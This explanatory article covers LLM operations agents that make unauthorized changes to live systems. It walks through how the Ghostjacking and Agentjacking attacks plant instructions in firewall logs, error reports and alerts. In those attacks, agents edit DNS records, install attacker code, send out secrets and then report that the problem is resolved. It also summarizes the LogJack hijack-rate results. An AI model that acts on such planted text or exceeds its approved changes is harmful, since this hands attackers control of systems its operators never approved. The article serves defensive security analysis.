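# Unauthorized settings changes by LLM agents with access to operational tools

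## Operational agents and unauthorized changes

Large language models (LLMs) are the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies now connect them to the tools that engineers use to run networks and cloud services. An operational agent is an LLM that calls these tools in a loop to read from or change a live system. Such an agent may search logs, read support tickets and respond to alerts. Some can also edit DNS records (which link a name to a network address), firewall rules (which determine what traffic may pass), access rights and router configurations. An agent makes an unauthorized change when it alters a live system without approval from a person or process with authority over that system, even if the agent's credentials allow the change.

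An agent can make an unauthorized change by mistake, or because someone planted text in a ticket, log or alert that the agent then read. The second route is an unusual security problem because the attacker needs no password and exploits no bug in the router or firewall. The agent already has access, so the attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it.

### The agent loop

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for network and IT operations, describes what is new about these agents as "a single loop that reads, reasons, and acts." An invented example shows how the loop works.

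A network engineer at a retail chain asks an agent to find out why the Leeds store is losing packets, the small units in which networks carry data. The agent has three read tools, which only fetch information, and one write tool, which changes the state of a system. The read tools get a ticket, search a router's log, and read a router's traffic counters. The write tool applies a new configuration to a router.

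The software around the model first puts together a text containing the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the engineer's request. The model continues that text with a tool call, a structured request naming a tool and its arguments. Here the call is for the Leeds ticket. The software, not the model, runs the call, adds the result to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer version. The ticket contains the store manager's complaint and several replies, one of them from an outside firm that maintains the card terminals. The model's next call fetches six hours of the router's log, some lines of which contain device names that other machines supplied when they connected.

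The model could next produce another read call, such as one for the traffic counters, or a write call that changes the router's configuration. Both are a few words of structured text, and the tool name determines whether the call reads or changes settings. The software will execute either one unless a safeguard between the model and the router blocks it.

By now the model has received the engineer's request, the ticket and the log as one stream of text. Labels usually mark which parts came from the operator and which from a tool, and developers train models to take account of them. But the labels are themselves text in that stream, so a sentence in the ticket can still influence the next tool call in the same way as the engineer's request. A conventional log-search program does not have this problem, because it matches the characters in a log line against a pattern and never treats them as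 a command.

In *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of attacks on and by agents, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call this failure "instruction boundary collapse," meaning that the system does not separate the instructions it should follow from the content it should only process. Bilal and colleagues make a related argument about operations work, that we can no longer treat language as a harmless interface once it is used to operate tools.

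### Settings, and how organizations approve changes to them

A setting is a stored value that governs how a system behaves until someone changes it. Examples include DNS records, firewall rules, permissions and the largest packet size that the Leeds router will accept on a link. A new firewall rule stays in force after the agent has answered and the engineer has closed the window. Reading the traffic counters changes no settings, and neither does restarting the router, although a restart interrupts service for a minute or two.

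Most organizations of any size require approval before engineers change important settings, even when their logins allow the change. Someone files a request that describes the change, the device it applies to and the reason for it, and an approver responsible for the system accepts or refuses. The approval normally comes with a time window, often at night, and a plan for undoing the change if it goes badly. Organizations also approve some routine changes in advance as a class, such as a script blocking any address after a thousand failed logins. The definition of an unauthorized change therefore mentions a process as well as a person, because a change can have proper approval even if no human looked at that instance.

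In the Leeds example, the engineer asked the agent only to find a cause, so her request did not approve any change. If she had asked it to fix the problem, and had the authority to approve changes to that router, she would have approved something, though it is hard to say exactly what. Her request would arguably have covered lowering the maximum packet size, but surely not admitting traffic from an unknown outside address. Sensible people would disagree about many changes between these two, which is partly why written change requests specify the device and the new value.

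### Three test cases for "unauthorized"

Suppose that the agent's credentials let it configure only the Leeds router. The network manager has approved only one change, which is to lower the maximum packet size on that router between 22:00 and 23:00 on Tuesday. Text planted in the ticket now pushes the agent towards a different action.

1. **The credentials forbid the change.** The agent tries to reconfigure a router in the company's data centre. The router rejects the attempt, and no setting changes.
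2. **The credentials allow the change, but nobody approved it.** On Monday afternoon the agent adds a firewall rule on the Leeds router that admits traffic from an outside address. The router accepts the rule. No request for it exists anywhere. (The attack demonstration known as Ghostjacking belongs here.)
3. **Someone approved a different change.** The agent adds the same firewall rule at 22:15 on Tuesday, on the approved device and inside the approved window, in place of the new packet size.

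Ordinary access control handles the forbidden change but not the other two, because in those the agent passes every identity and permission check. Those two changes make agents with write tools a distinct problem. The mismatched change on Tuesday night is the harder one to detect, because anyone looking for signs of approval will find a request, an approver's name and an open change window. Detecting it requires comparing the actual setting and value with the approved ones. That comparison needs a change record, which is an entry in a separate, trusted system stating what was approved.

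For operational agents, a change is unauthorized in the sense that matters if no one in the organization who was entitled to decide on it did so. In access control, an action is authorized when the credentials permit it, and in that narrow sense the Leeds router did authorize Monday's firewall rule. An unauthorized change isn't necessarily harmful, since an unapproved rule might happen to fix the packet loss. Approved changes can also do damage, such as taking every till in the store offline.

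### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

Untrusted content is text that someone without authority over the agent's task could have written or influenced, such as the terminal firm's reply in the Leeds ticket or the device names in the log. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads while doing someone else's task, whereas in direct prompt injection the attacker types to the model as its user. The indirect form doesn't require access to the agent. If the help desk turns incoming email into ticket replies, a stranger with an email account may be able to send the Leeds agent text that the engineer may never see. Xu and colleagues list the collapse of the boundary between directives and content as the primary mechanism of this attack.

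In *Agentic Security*, a slide deck on emerging threats to agents, Sotiropoulos (2026) similarly attributes the problem to agents interpreting text as intent, which means a small planted instruction can flip an entire plan.

Indirect prompt injection describes how the attacker gets in, and the older idea of the confused deputy explains why the permission system does not then stop the attack. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that somebody tricks into using that authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler that had the right to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing file. A user who had no right to touch the billing file gave its name to the compiler as the place to put some output. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating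 system let it overwrite the bills.

The Leeds agent is in the same position as the compiler. Its credentials are genuine and the router checks them correctly, but the change serves the wishes of whoever wrote a ticket reply. The parallel is incomplete, though. Hardy's remedy was to have the user pass the compiler the right to write to a file along with the file's name, so that the compiler could not accidentally use its own authority to carry out someone else's request. A sentence in a ticket carries no such right, so the model can judge it only by its wording and its place in the stream.

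### Where OWASP's categories put the failure

Security teams often classify such failures with lists from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an online community led by a nonprofit foundation. Its top-ten lists have become a common baseline in security programmes, according to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. In December 2025, OWASP published a list for agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced it as a response to incidents that had already happened.

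The entry closest to the Leeds firewall rule is ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, describes it as an agent using valid tools for harmful ends. Attackers influence which tool the agent picks or what arguments it supplies, but the resulting sequence of calls has the right permissions and stays "in policy." His example is a tool connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside tools and data. The tool accepts loose natural-language commands to clean out old items and report on the result. An attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old. The agent deletes them, then sends the summary and the affected data outside the company through an email tool it is allowed to use. Microsoft attributes ASI02 to unsafe chaining of tools, ambiguous instructions and manipulated tool outputs. Ambiguous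 instructions can cause misuse without an attacker, so the category covers more than planted text.

People easily confuse ASI02 with two related categories. One is ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, in which someone replaces the agent's objective. Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify the EchoLeak attack under ASI01. In the variant that Sotiropoulos describes, a company receives an email with hidden instructions, a user later asks Microsoft's Copilot assistant to summarise the thread, and the assistant goes from summarising to sending out earlier messages and attachments. The Leeds equivalent would be a ticket reply that makes the agent stop investigating the packet loss and start opening the firewall.

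An agent can misuse a tool while still pursuing its assigned goal. For example, the ticket reply might instead falsely claim that the firewall is dropping traffic from the card terminals and that a new rule is the known fix. The agent then adds the rule to solve the engineer's problem, using a proper tool and valid credentials, but the rule lets in the outside address. A defence that only checks whether an agent departs from its assigned task could miss this.

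The other related category is excessive agency, from OWASP's separate list for LLM applications in general. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model outputs, whatever caused the model to malfunction. It is a design fault that exists before anyone plants anything. The entry lists three root causes, which the Leeds agent can illustrate. Its job was diagnosis, yet it had a write tool (excessive functionality). Its credentials covered the router's whole configuration (excessive permissions). The software applied the firewall rule without asking a human (excessive autonomy). The category remains in the current edition of the list, which OWASP (2026) published in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that excessive agency ranks third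 in that edition and prompt injection is still first.

One incident can easily fall under all three headings, as when planted text replaces an agent's goal and the agent pursues the new goal by misusing a write tool it should never have had. Sotiropoulos also files similar cases under other entries. In his case for ASI04, on supply chains, a GitHub tool returns output that suggests follow-up actions, and the agent takes them for workflow guidance and carries them out with its own credentials. For ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse, he uses the phrase "confused deputy" itself. A powerful GitHub token leaks from one agent to a less privileged one, and an attacker's request to the second agent makes a private repository public. That is a settings change in the strict sense, but it depends on a leaked token, whereas the Leeds agent needs only its own credentials. The labels are useful for sorting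 incidents and checking a design for omissions, but less good at explaining why a given change went through.

The concept of excessive agency also suggests a partial remedy. OWASP would advise taking the write tool away from an agent that only diagnoses, and for that agent the advice is sound. But some companies want an agent that makes changes, and such an agent needs at least the write tool and the matching credentials. With only those permissions, it can still create a firewall rule that nobody approved. Microsoft notes more generally that a system can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a human would be unlikely to approve.

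### What operations agents may do in 2026

Bilal and colleagues report that operators in early deployments used LLMs mostly to aggregate events, analyse incidents afterwards and build queries. LLM systems now also plan several steps, call command-line tools and change configurations directly. They can access monitoring systems, log stores, configuration repositories, software deployment pipelines, network controllers and ticketing systems.

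The survey arranges these systems on a ladder of autonomy. A read-only assistant that retrieves and summarises information stands at the bottom. Above it come systems that recommend queries, hypotheses and manual procedures, and then systems that draft mitigations and configuration changes and run safety checks on them. At the top is a controller that continuously submits changes and verifies the results itself. Each rung $k$ has the form

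$$A_k = (T_k^{\text{read}},\ T_k^{\text{write}},\ G_k)$$

where the two $T$ terms are the sets of read and write tools available on that rung, and $G_k$ is the set of gates that no action may bypass, such as policy checks, approvals and rules for rolling a change back. The Leeds agent has three read tools, one write tool and an empty $G_k$. Bilal and colleagues further split write authority into proposing and executing, so that a system may draft a change without having the power to apply it. In their own worked example a service slows down after a routine software deployment. The agent looks up recent changes, runs a few well-chosen queries and proposes a mitigation, such as switching off a new feature. Any write action then has to go through policy checks and a trial on a small part of the system, with triggers that reverse it if something goes wrong.

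That example describes how such a system should work, but there is less evidence that real ones work that way. Bilal and colleagues drew on 185 records, from a search that ran to 28 August 2026. They found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and substantially less complete evidence as systems approach configuration change and closed-loop operation. They also warn that, while a conventional program that verifies network configurations can justify putting a gate in front of an agent, its track record does not show that any LLM agent has used such a gate successfully. A literature review cannot establish how many companies already give their agents write tools, but this one indicates that those companies are relying on the least tested part of the field.

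## How planted text becomes a settings change

The clearest public example of an agent making an unauthorized change is an attack demonstration called Ghostjacking. Tenet Security, an Israeli startup that sells protection against misbehaving agents, presented it on 9 August 2026 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The attack targets a website that uses Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, for both its firewall and its DNS records. An outsider sends the site a malicious request, which the firewall blocks. An agent later reviews the firewall's log and changes the DNS records so that the site's traffic can go to the attacker.

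The attack has six steps, which happen in order. An outsider gets text into a record, and a routine request makes the agent fetch that record. The model treats the text as a problem to fix and selects a write tool. The tool runs with the operator's credentials, and the agent reports that the problem is solved. Preventing any of the first five steps prevents the change.

### Getting the text in front of the agent

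A web application firewall blocks requests to a website that look like attacks and logs them for analysts to study. The sender of a request fills in its User-Agent header, which normally names the sender's browser. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that Tenet put its instruction in this header and made the rest of the request suspicious enough for the firewall to block. The firewall then copied the header word for word into its log. In a statement carried by SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, Tenet says the attack gets in because Cloudflare's rule blocks the request.

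This step requires a record that strangers can write to and a logging system that keeps their text intact. Firewall logs usually meet both conditions, since altering the sender's text would make the log poorer evidence about the sender. Antipov (2026) reports in *Межсетевой экран заблокировал атаку — а потом сам её и провёл* that the firewall blocked the malicious request every time Tenet checked, so a better firewall would not help. Cutting the header short or hiding it from the agent would stop the attack at this step, but analysts would lose one of the clues they use to recognise attack tools.

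Somebody must then ask the agent to look at the logs. In Tenet's scenario, an analyst makes an ordinary request for a review of blocked events. The attacker doesn't control when the analyst asks or which log entries the agent's query returns. A review of the last hour will miss a blocked request from yesterday, and a busy site may log more blocked requests than an agent can read. But sending a blocked request takes almost no effort, so the attacker can send many.

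The attack would fail at this step if the agent received only totals, such as the number of blocked requests per country, because a count can't contain a planted sentence. But the agent then couldn't investigate a particular event, which is often what the analyst wants it to do.

### From a log entry to a write call

Telemetry means the logs, metrics, traces and alerts that systems emit about themselves. Tenet disguised its instruction as telemetry from a security scanner, so the log entry appeared to report a fault in the company's DNS and how to fix it. The attack works only if the model treats the report as genuine and the fix as part of its job.

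Reports differ on what the analyst had asked for. SC Media describes users who ask the agent to review and fix errors, while SecurityWeek describes a request only to review the event. As with the Leeds engineer, someone who asks for a fix approves more than someone who asks for a review, but neither has approved pointing the company's domain at a stranger's server. The wording probably affects how readily the model acts, so a success rate measured with one request may not hold for the other.

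The attack fails if the model ignores the instruction or reports it as suspicious, but attackers can adapt to refusals. Tenet set up two separate AI sessions, one as attacker and one as target, with memory switched off so that neither had information about the other. According to SecurityWeek, each refusal by the target revealed wording that it would accept, and the attacking session used this to revise the attack until it worked. Anyone who can run the same model privately can rehearse this way before sending any requests to the real company.

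Once the model accepts the finding, it needs a write tool that can carry out the remedy. The agent in Tenet's live demonstration ran in Cursor, an AI code editor, and had two MCP connections. One could read data through the query language GraphQL. The other had a tool called "execute" with write access to Cloudflare's API, which software uses to change Cloudflare settings. Each connection is reasonable for some job, but together they let a log entry lead to a DNS edit. IANS Research's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) warns that giving one agent both kinds of access lets outsiders issue commands through any log field they can fill in.

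The tool's name may also affect how easily a reviewer can spot a settings change. The Leeds agent had one tool for changing the router and others for reading, so a reviewer could tell at once which call changed something. A general tool such as "execute" presumably handles many kinds of API call, so a reviewer would have to read the arguments to see whether a call changes a setting.

An agent with no write tool cannot make the DNS change. It can still repeat the false finding in its report, and a hurried analyst might then make the change by hand.

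### The change and the report of success

Le Fil IA's *La faille de sécurité d'un agent IA ayant détourné le DNS* (2026) points out that the software around the model runs the call with credentials the operator gave the agent, perhaps months earlier. If those credentials cover DNS edits, Cloudflare accepts the call. In the live demonstration, the agent changed an A record, which gives the numerical address for a name, and added a CNAME record, which makes one name an alias for another. SC Media reports that these two changes let an attacker reroute the company's web and email traffic.

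Narrower credentials would stop the call, and requiring a person to approve it first might too. SC Media and SecurityWeek do not report whether an approval prompt appeared in Tenet's tests. A prompt helps only if the person reading it notices that nobody asked for a DNS change, which is easy to miss when the agent has just reported a DNS fault.

Finally, the agent tells the analyst that it has resolved the issue. The model may believe this, since a model that accepted the planted finding would write the same report after a real repair. The new DNS records are already in force by then, so a better report could only help someone reverse the change sooner. The analyst has very little chance of spotting the problem from the word "resolved", but would have a fair chance if the report showed the old and new addresses side by side. A separate alert, sent to the owner of the DNS records whenever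 one changes, would work regardless of what the agent reports.

### The 9-in-10 figure

Tenet reports that the Cloudflare attack worked 9 times out of 10. SC Media attributes that rate to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet 4.6 model. The live demonstration used the Cursor agent, for which SC Media gives no success rate. Le Fil IA, summarising a VentureBeat article, makes the same distinction. Antipov and SecurityWeek mention only Claude Code when describing the Cloudflare attack, which could lead readers to think one agent produced both results. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, the tests with Claude Code used Cloudflare's own recommended setup, in which case careless configuration would not explain the high rate.

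Security researchers call a figure like this an attack success rate, meaning the share of trials in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. It is easy to read too much into it. For a single planted request, the chance of an unauthorized change is

$$P(\text{change}) = P(\text{logged}) \times P(\text{read} \mid \text{logged}) \times P(\text{change} \mid \text{read})$$

In a test of this kind, the researchers plant the text and then have the agent review it, so the first two factors are close to 1 and the 9 in 10 figure estimates only the last factor. That factor depends mainly on the agent's susceptibility, the probability that it acts on a planted instruction after reading it. If a real review picks up the planted entry one time in twenty, the chance of success per request is $0.05 \times 0.9$, or 4.5%. That is still a serious risk if the attacker can keep trying.

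The estimate is also imprecise. If it comes from ten independent runs, the standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to more than 99%. Even the low end would be alarming for an agent that can edit DNS records, but the range is too wide to rank Claude Code against other agents.

Tenet sells protection for agents, so it has a commercial interest in the Ghostjacking result and in the conclusion it draws, that the real remedy is to monitor and control what agents do as they run. SiliconANGLE (2026) covered the company's launch in June, shortly after Tenet published its first attack of this kind. No independent group appears to have published a reproduction. *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*, a page by another security vendor, PointGuard AI, notes that all the reported attacks were controlled laboratory tests. The demonstration is good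 evidence that the whole chain can work against widely used products, but weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed in a company that Tenet did not set up.

Claims about how many companies are exposed are weaker still. Infosecurity Magazine's article calls half of the Fortune 500 vulnerable, apparently based on how many of those companies use Cloudflare or Datadog, a monitoring service. A Cloudflare customer is exposed to this attack only if it also has an agent that reads the firewall log and can edit DNS. Antipov relays a large estimate that Tenet extrapolated from public material about a few dozen companies, but cautions that it indicates how common the setup might be, not how many breaches occurred.

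TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes another study, which offers some evidence from real company networks. Researchers examined 6,214 websites belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. Many of the sites publish documentation files for AI agents to read, and on 120 of them the files pointed to software packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of these names and hosted packages that sent them a signal when installed. The first signal from a Fortune 500 company came within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The researchers attributed the installations to agents including Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Nobody had planted an instruction in the documentation, and the agents installed code instead of changing a setting. But agents inside real companies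 did act on text they found on a website, which is the step in the Ghostjacking chain that a sceptic might most doubt outside a laboratory.

### Agentjacking and planted error reports

Tenet Security had published a closely related attack, which it called Agentjacking, on 9 June in *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026). The attack uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. When a web page crashes in a visitor's browser, code in the page sends Sentry a report, using an identifier called a Data Source Name (DSN). The DSN lets its holder submit reports but not read them. Every visitor's browser needs it, so Sentry documents it as safe to put in a page's public code.

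An outsider can therefore submit a report of a crash that never happened. Tenet's fake reports included text that looked like Sentry's advice on fixing the error. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the error, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server. The agent treated the advice as genuine and ran a command that installed Tenet's package with the developer's privileges. An attacker could then have obtained cloud keys, code-repository tokens and other secrets from the developer's machine.

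The steps match the Cloudflare case until the last tool call, which runs code on a laptop instead of editing a setting. An attacker with stolen cloud keys can still change settings without further help from the agent. But an organization would look for the two in different places, because stolen keys may show up as logins from an unfamiliar machine, whereas the DNS edit comes from the company's own agent.

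Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* likens the attack to indirect prompt injection. The comparison fits because the developer asks for a repair and the agent runs a command from text a stranger wrote. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, agents ran the code even when told to ignore it, so a warning in the agent's instructions is not a dependable defence.

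Tenet also says that it found 2,388 exposed organizations. That count covers only the first step of the attack, since an exposed DSN lets an outsider submit a false report, but the organization may not have an agent that reads its reports. Tenet's statement that over 100 agents acted on planted errors is more relevant. The company describes this as controlled testing, yet it also claims confirmed execution at organizations ranging from a Fortune 500 enterprise to independent developers. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* takes this to mean that Tenet compromised several Fortune 500 companies. If agents at those companies ran the package, the result is stronger evidence than a laboratory test, because Tenet did not choose their tools or settings. It is unclear whether any criminal has used the method.

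At DEF CON, Tenet added a version that works through Datadog. Anyone can often find the Datadog key meant for the public part of a company's website, and an attacker can use it to create a false urgent alert. An engineer then asks an agent to check for errors. In Tenet's test, Claude Code, again on Sonnet 4.6, read the alert, ran the attacker's command and sent out secrets, including cloud credentials.

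### Transfer from one agent to another

The DEF CON talk also showed that one agent can read the planted text and another can act on it. Sentry has its own AI agent, Seer, which analyses error reports. In Tenet's account, Cursor asks Sentry about an error, and Seer reads the fake report and adopts the attacker's proposed fix as its own conclusion. Cursor trusts that analysis and runs the attacker's package. SC Media names Codex as another agent that could receive such an analysis.

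Cursor receives an ordinary analysis from a well-known company's product, with no indication that a stranger supplied its key sentence. Antipov points out that Cursor never receives the original planted instruction directly. A filter that screens raw error reports before they reach Cursor would therefore have nothing to screen.

Taking write tools away from any agent that reads untrusted content may not stop planted text from changing settings. The retail chain could split the Leeds job between one agent that reads tickets and logs but can't change anything, and another that configures routers but never sees a ticket. If the router agent acts on the ticket agent's conclusions, a planted sentence can still affect the router's settings, even though each agent's permissions look sensible on their own.

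One way to break the transfer is to attach a trust level to every piece of text and let no output rank higher than the least trusted thing that went into it:

$$\text{trust}(\text{output}) = \min_i\ \text{trust}(\text{input}_i)$$

Under this rule, Seer's analysis of a public error report would be as untrusted as the report, and Cursor's software could block commands based on that analysis. But operations work consists largely of reading logs, tickets and alerts, so nearly every conclusion would carry the lowest trust level. Someone would still have to decide which conclusions an agent may act on.

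The evidence for transfer between agents is weaker than the evidence for attacks on a single agent. Neither SC Media nor SecurityWeek gives a success rate for transfer, and Seer is only one product. But there is no obvious reason transfer would be limited to Sentry, since any agent that summarises outside text for another agent could pass on a planted claim.

### How the vendors responded

Sentry declined to fix the root cause of Agentjacking, according to Callahan's *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34*. A complete fix would be hard because Sentry has to accept error reports from any visitor's browser and has no reliable way to tell a real crash from an invented one.

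Antipov says Tenet reported to Datadog on 17 June, and Infosecurity Magazine says Tenet notified Cloudflare the same month. Tenet told SC Media that it had reported everything and that whatever was fixable had been fixed before the talk. It called what remains "a design reality" that the platforms acknowledge they cannot close at their end. Tenet's account of the platforms' position may understate what they can do. Cloudflare provides both the firewall log and the DNS service, so it could in principle ask a human to confirm any DNS edit that arrives through an agent's connection. This would leave the planted text in place but interrupt the attack before the DNS change.

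Tenet had found a flaw in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, that let a poisoned document send data past the app's network restrictions. Anthropic could patch this flaw, and did so before the talk, because the restrictions were failing to block traffic they were meant to block. In the Cloudflare attack, by contrast, the firewall, the log and the DNS service all worked as designed.

### Why access controls see nothing wrong

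Le Fil IA reports that the workstation security products, the firewall and the identity system raised no alarm during Ghostjacking, because nothing broke their rules. Tenet writes of Agentjacking that "Every step is authorized, which is why no security control sees it." These attacks go undetected because an access control system allows or refuses each call based on who is making it, what action they want and which resource it affects, without considering earlier calls.

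The Cloudflare attack requires four decisions from such a system. The firewall refuses the outsider's request. Cloudflare lets the agent read the firewall log with the analyst's access because the analyst may read logs. It then lets the agent change an A record and add a CNAME record because the credentials cover DNS edits. All four decisions are correct under the rules. The fault is in how the calls relate, which none of the individual checks covers. The change to the A record carries out a demand from the sender of the blocked request.

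Stricter rules of the same kind won't solve this. Suppose that the company moves its website to a new host next month and an engineer asks the agent to update the A record. That call has the same identity, action and resource as the attacker's. Write the access decision as a function $f$ of those three things. Then

$$f(\text{agent},\ \text{edit},\ \text{A record})$$

has one value, and it must either allow both changes or refuse both. If the company wants an agent that can move the website, the rule will also let the attacker's edit through.

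The two calls differ in the address they write into the record. A check could compare that address with the right one if a change record gave it. It could instead use the session history to detect that the address first appeared in a log entry written by a stranger.

Tenet favours monitoring the session, although the company also says, in a statement that IANS Research quotes, that the attack involves "nothing out of behavior." Both claims can hold if the monitor runs alongside the agent and has access to both what the agent has just read and what it is about to do. A security product on the analyst's laptop or a permission check at Cloudflare receives only the resulting call.

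## Why models treat operational text as permission

A log entry can lead a model to change a setting only if the model treats the entry's text as a reason to act. Conventional software prevents this by keeping commands and data apart. For example, a database can receive a query and a customer's name through separate channels, so nothing in the name can alter the query. An LLM receives commands and data in the same text, with only labels to separate them. It also infers who is speaking from how a passage is written, which the passage's writer controls. Operations work makes the problem worse because genuine logs, tickets and runbooks (written procedures for handling known faults) often contain commands that someone should run.

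### How a model infers who is speaking

The labels are role tags. The surrounding software places them around each piece of text to mark it as the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own reasoning, its answer or the output of a tool. Developers train models to give these roles different authority. The operator's standing instructions take priority over the user's requests, and the model should treat tool output as information rather than as instructions. The Leeds agent should therefore treat a ticket reply as evidence about the packet loss, whatever its wording.

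Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags really determine how a model represents the source of a passage. They wrapped the same pieces of ordinary web text in each of the five role tags and recorded the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token (a word or part of a word). They then trained a simple classifier, known as a linear probe, to predict the tag from those numbers. Because the wording was identical under every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. Its output for the user role, which they call Userness, is

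$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state for token $t$.

The researchers then put tags and wording in conflict by wrapping users' messages from 200 real conversations in the tool tag, which imitates an instruction planted in a ticket or web page. Userness stayed between 76% and 88% across four models, when it should have fallen to nearly zero if it depended on the tags. Although the probe had learned only from tags, it classified the messages by their style.

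They also ran 1,000 attacks on an agent that had to summarise web pages. Each page hid the same command to send out a secret file, and only the text framing the command varied. The command worked in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the highest. Framings that claimed the command came from the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness. Claiming a source in ordinary words therefore moved the model's internal state in the same direction as a real tag.

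Ye and colleagues probed only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may behave differently. Tags may also still leave a trace in a model's hidden states. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) trained probes that identified the true source of a passage with 97.5% to 100% accuracy in four open-weight models. The two results are compatible if the hidden states carry the tag but the style of a passage has more effect on what the model does next. It remains unclear whether the tag influences tool calls at all. Leong altered the hidden states along the directions that encode the source in 1,895 trials, and in none of them did this change whether the model mentioned the tool.

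*ASIDE*, a proposal from 2025, would build a more durable mark into the model. In a standard model, a word enters the computation as the same list of numbers, or embedding, whether it comes from the engineer's request or from a log. *ASIDE* (2025) applies a fixed rotation $R$ to the embedding of every word $w$ that arrives as data:

$$e_{\text{data}}(w) = R\, e_{\text{instruction}}(w)$$

Further training then teaches the model to treat the rotated words as content and the others as instructions. An attacker can't imitate the rotation by writing like a user, because the software applies it based on where the text came from. But the rotation shows only where text came from. The agent must still decide whether to use a command it finds in a log, and in operations it sometimes should.

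### Real logs contain commands that someone should run

Suppose the engineer asks the Leeds agent to fix the packet loss, and the network team has written in the ticket that the link needs a maximum packet size of 1,400 bytes. The agent should use that number. If it ignored everything in tool output, planted text couldn't mislead it, but it would be useless for repairs.

*Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) measures this dependence in 29 legitimate privileged decisions by agents, estimating whether the user's words or a tool's output contributed more to each. The user's words contributed more in 75% of cases where the user supplied the value that the action needed, but in only 16.7% of cases where the agent had to fetch it with a tool. A defence that blocked any action driven mainly by tool output would therefore block much of the work that people delegate to agents. The sample is small, and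 the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 16 to 94 percentage points, so the direction of the difference is better established than its size.

Outsiders write parts of the same records. Besides the browser header that Tenet used, *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) lists stored file names and web request parameters as text that an adversary can choose and that appears verbatim in cloud telemetry. The network team's advice and a stranger's planted fix may appear a few lines apart in the same format, each with a fault, a cause and a remedy. They differ in who wrote them and whether that person had authority over the router, and the model often can't determine either from the text.

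### The LogJack experiment

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how often models act on fixes planted in cloud logs. Shah works for Amazon but did the study independently. The 42 test items, stored in real Amazon cloud services, include application logs, error reports, software build output and records of account activity. Thirty-two contain an attack, and the other ten are controls with realistic errors and no planted text. Some controls describe incidents that staff have already resolved, to test whether a model repeats the old repair.

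The attacks aim to widen access rights, send out data, change configurations, create resources or run an attacker's code. Shah wrote them at three levels of difficulty. Obvious attacks are openly labeled as overrides. Disguised attacks imitate an operations team's writing and include invented runbook numbers. Obfuscated attacks split a command across several lines or hide it in structured data.

Each model had three read tools and two tools for running commands. The test software intercepted and classified the commands without executing them, and it stopped a trial at the first dangerous one. Shah ran eight models on 9 and 10 April 2026 under three different prompts:

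- **Active:** the model investigates production issues and can run commands to investigate and fix them.
- **Passive:** the same, plus an instruction to report findings and not to execute any fixes.
- **Encouraged:** the model must use its tools, and should execute a fix directly when it identifies one.

Every model faced every item five times under each prompt, which makes 160 attack trials and 50 control trials per model and prompt.

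Shah reports two rates. The hijack rate is the share of attack trials in which the first dangerous command matches the planted one word for word. The influence rate is the share in which the model issues any dangerous command. If a planted fix opens one firewall port and the model opens exactly that port, the trial counts towards both rates. If the model instead opens the whole firewall to see whether that helps, the trial counts only towards the influence rate.

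| Model | Hijack rate, active | Influence rate, active | Trials in which the model flagged an attack, active | Hijack rate, passive | Dangerous commands on benign logs, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0 of 160 | 30.0% | 22 of 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 10 of 160 | 1.9% | 1 of 50 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 15 of 160 | 0.0% | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 14 of 160 | 0.6% | 0 of 50 |
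| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 16 of 160 | 0.0% | 2 of 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 34 of 160 | 0.0% | 0 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 128 of 160 | 0.6% | 9 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 115 of 160 | 0.0% | 0 of 50 |

The hijack rate alone makes several models look safer than they are. Devstral ran the planted command in fewer than one trial in six but ran something dangerous in more than half. Sonnet never ran a planted command as its first dangerous one, but it ran other dangerous commands in 31 trials. Those trials stopped at that point, so Sonnet had no chance to run the planted command afterward, which makes its 0% hijack rate slightly less reassuring.

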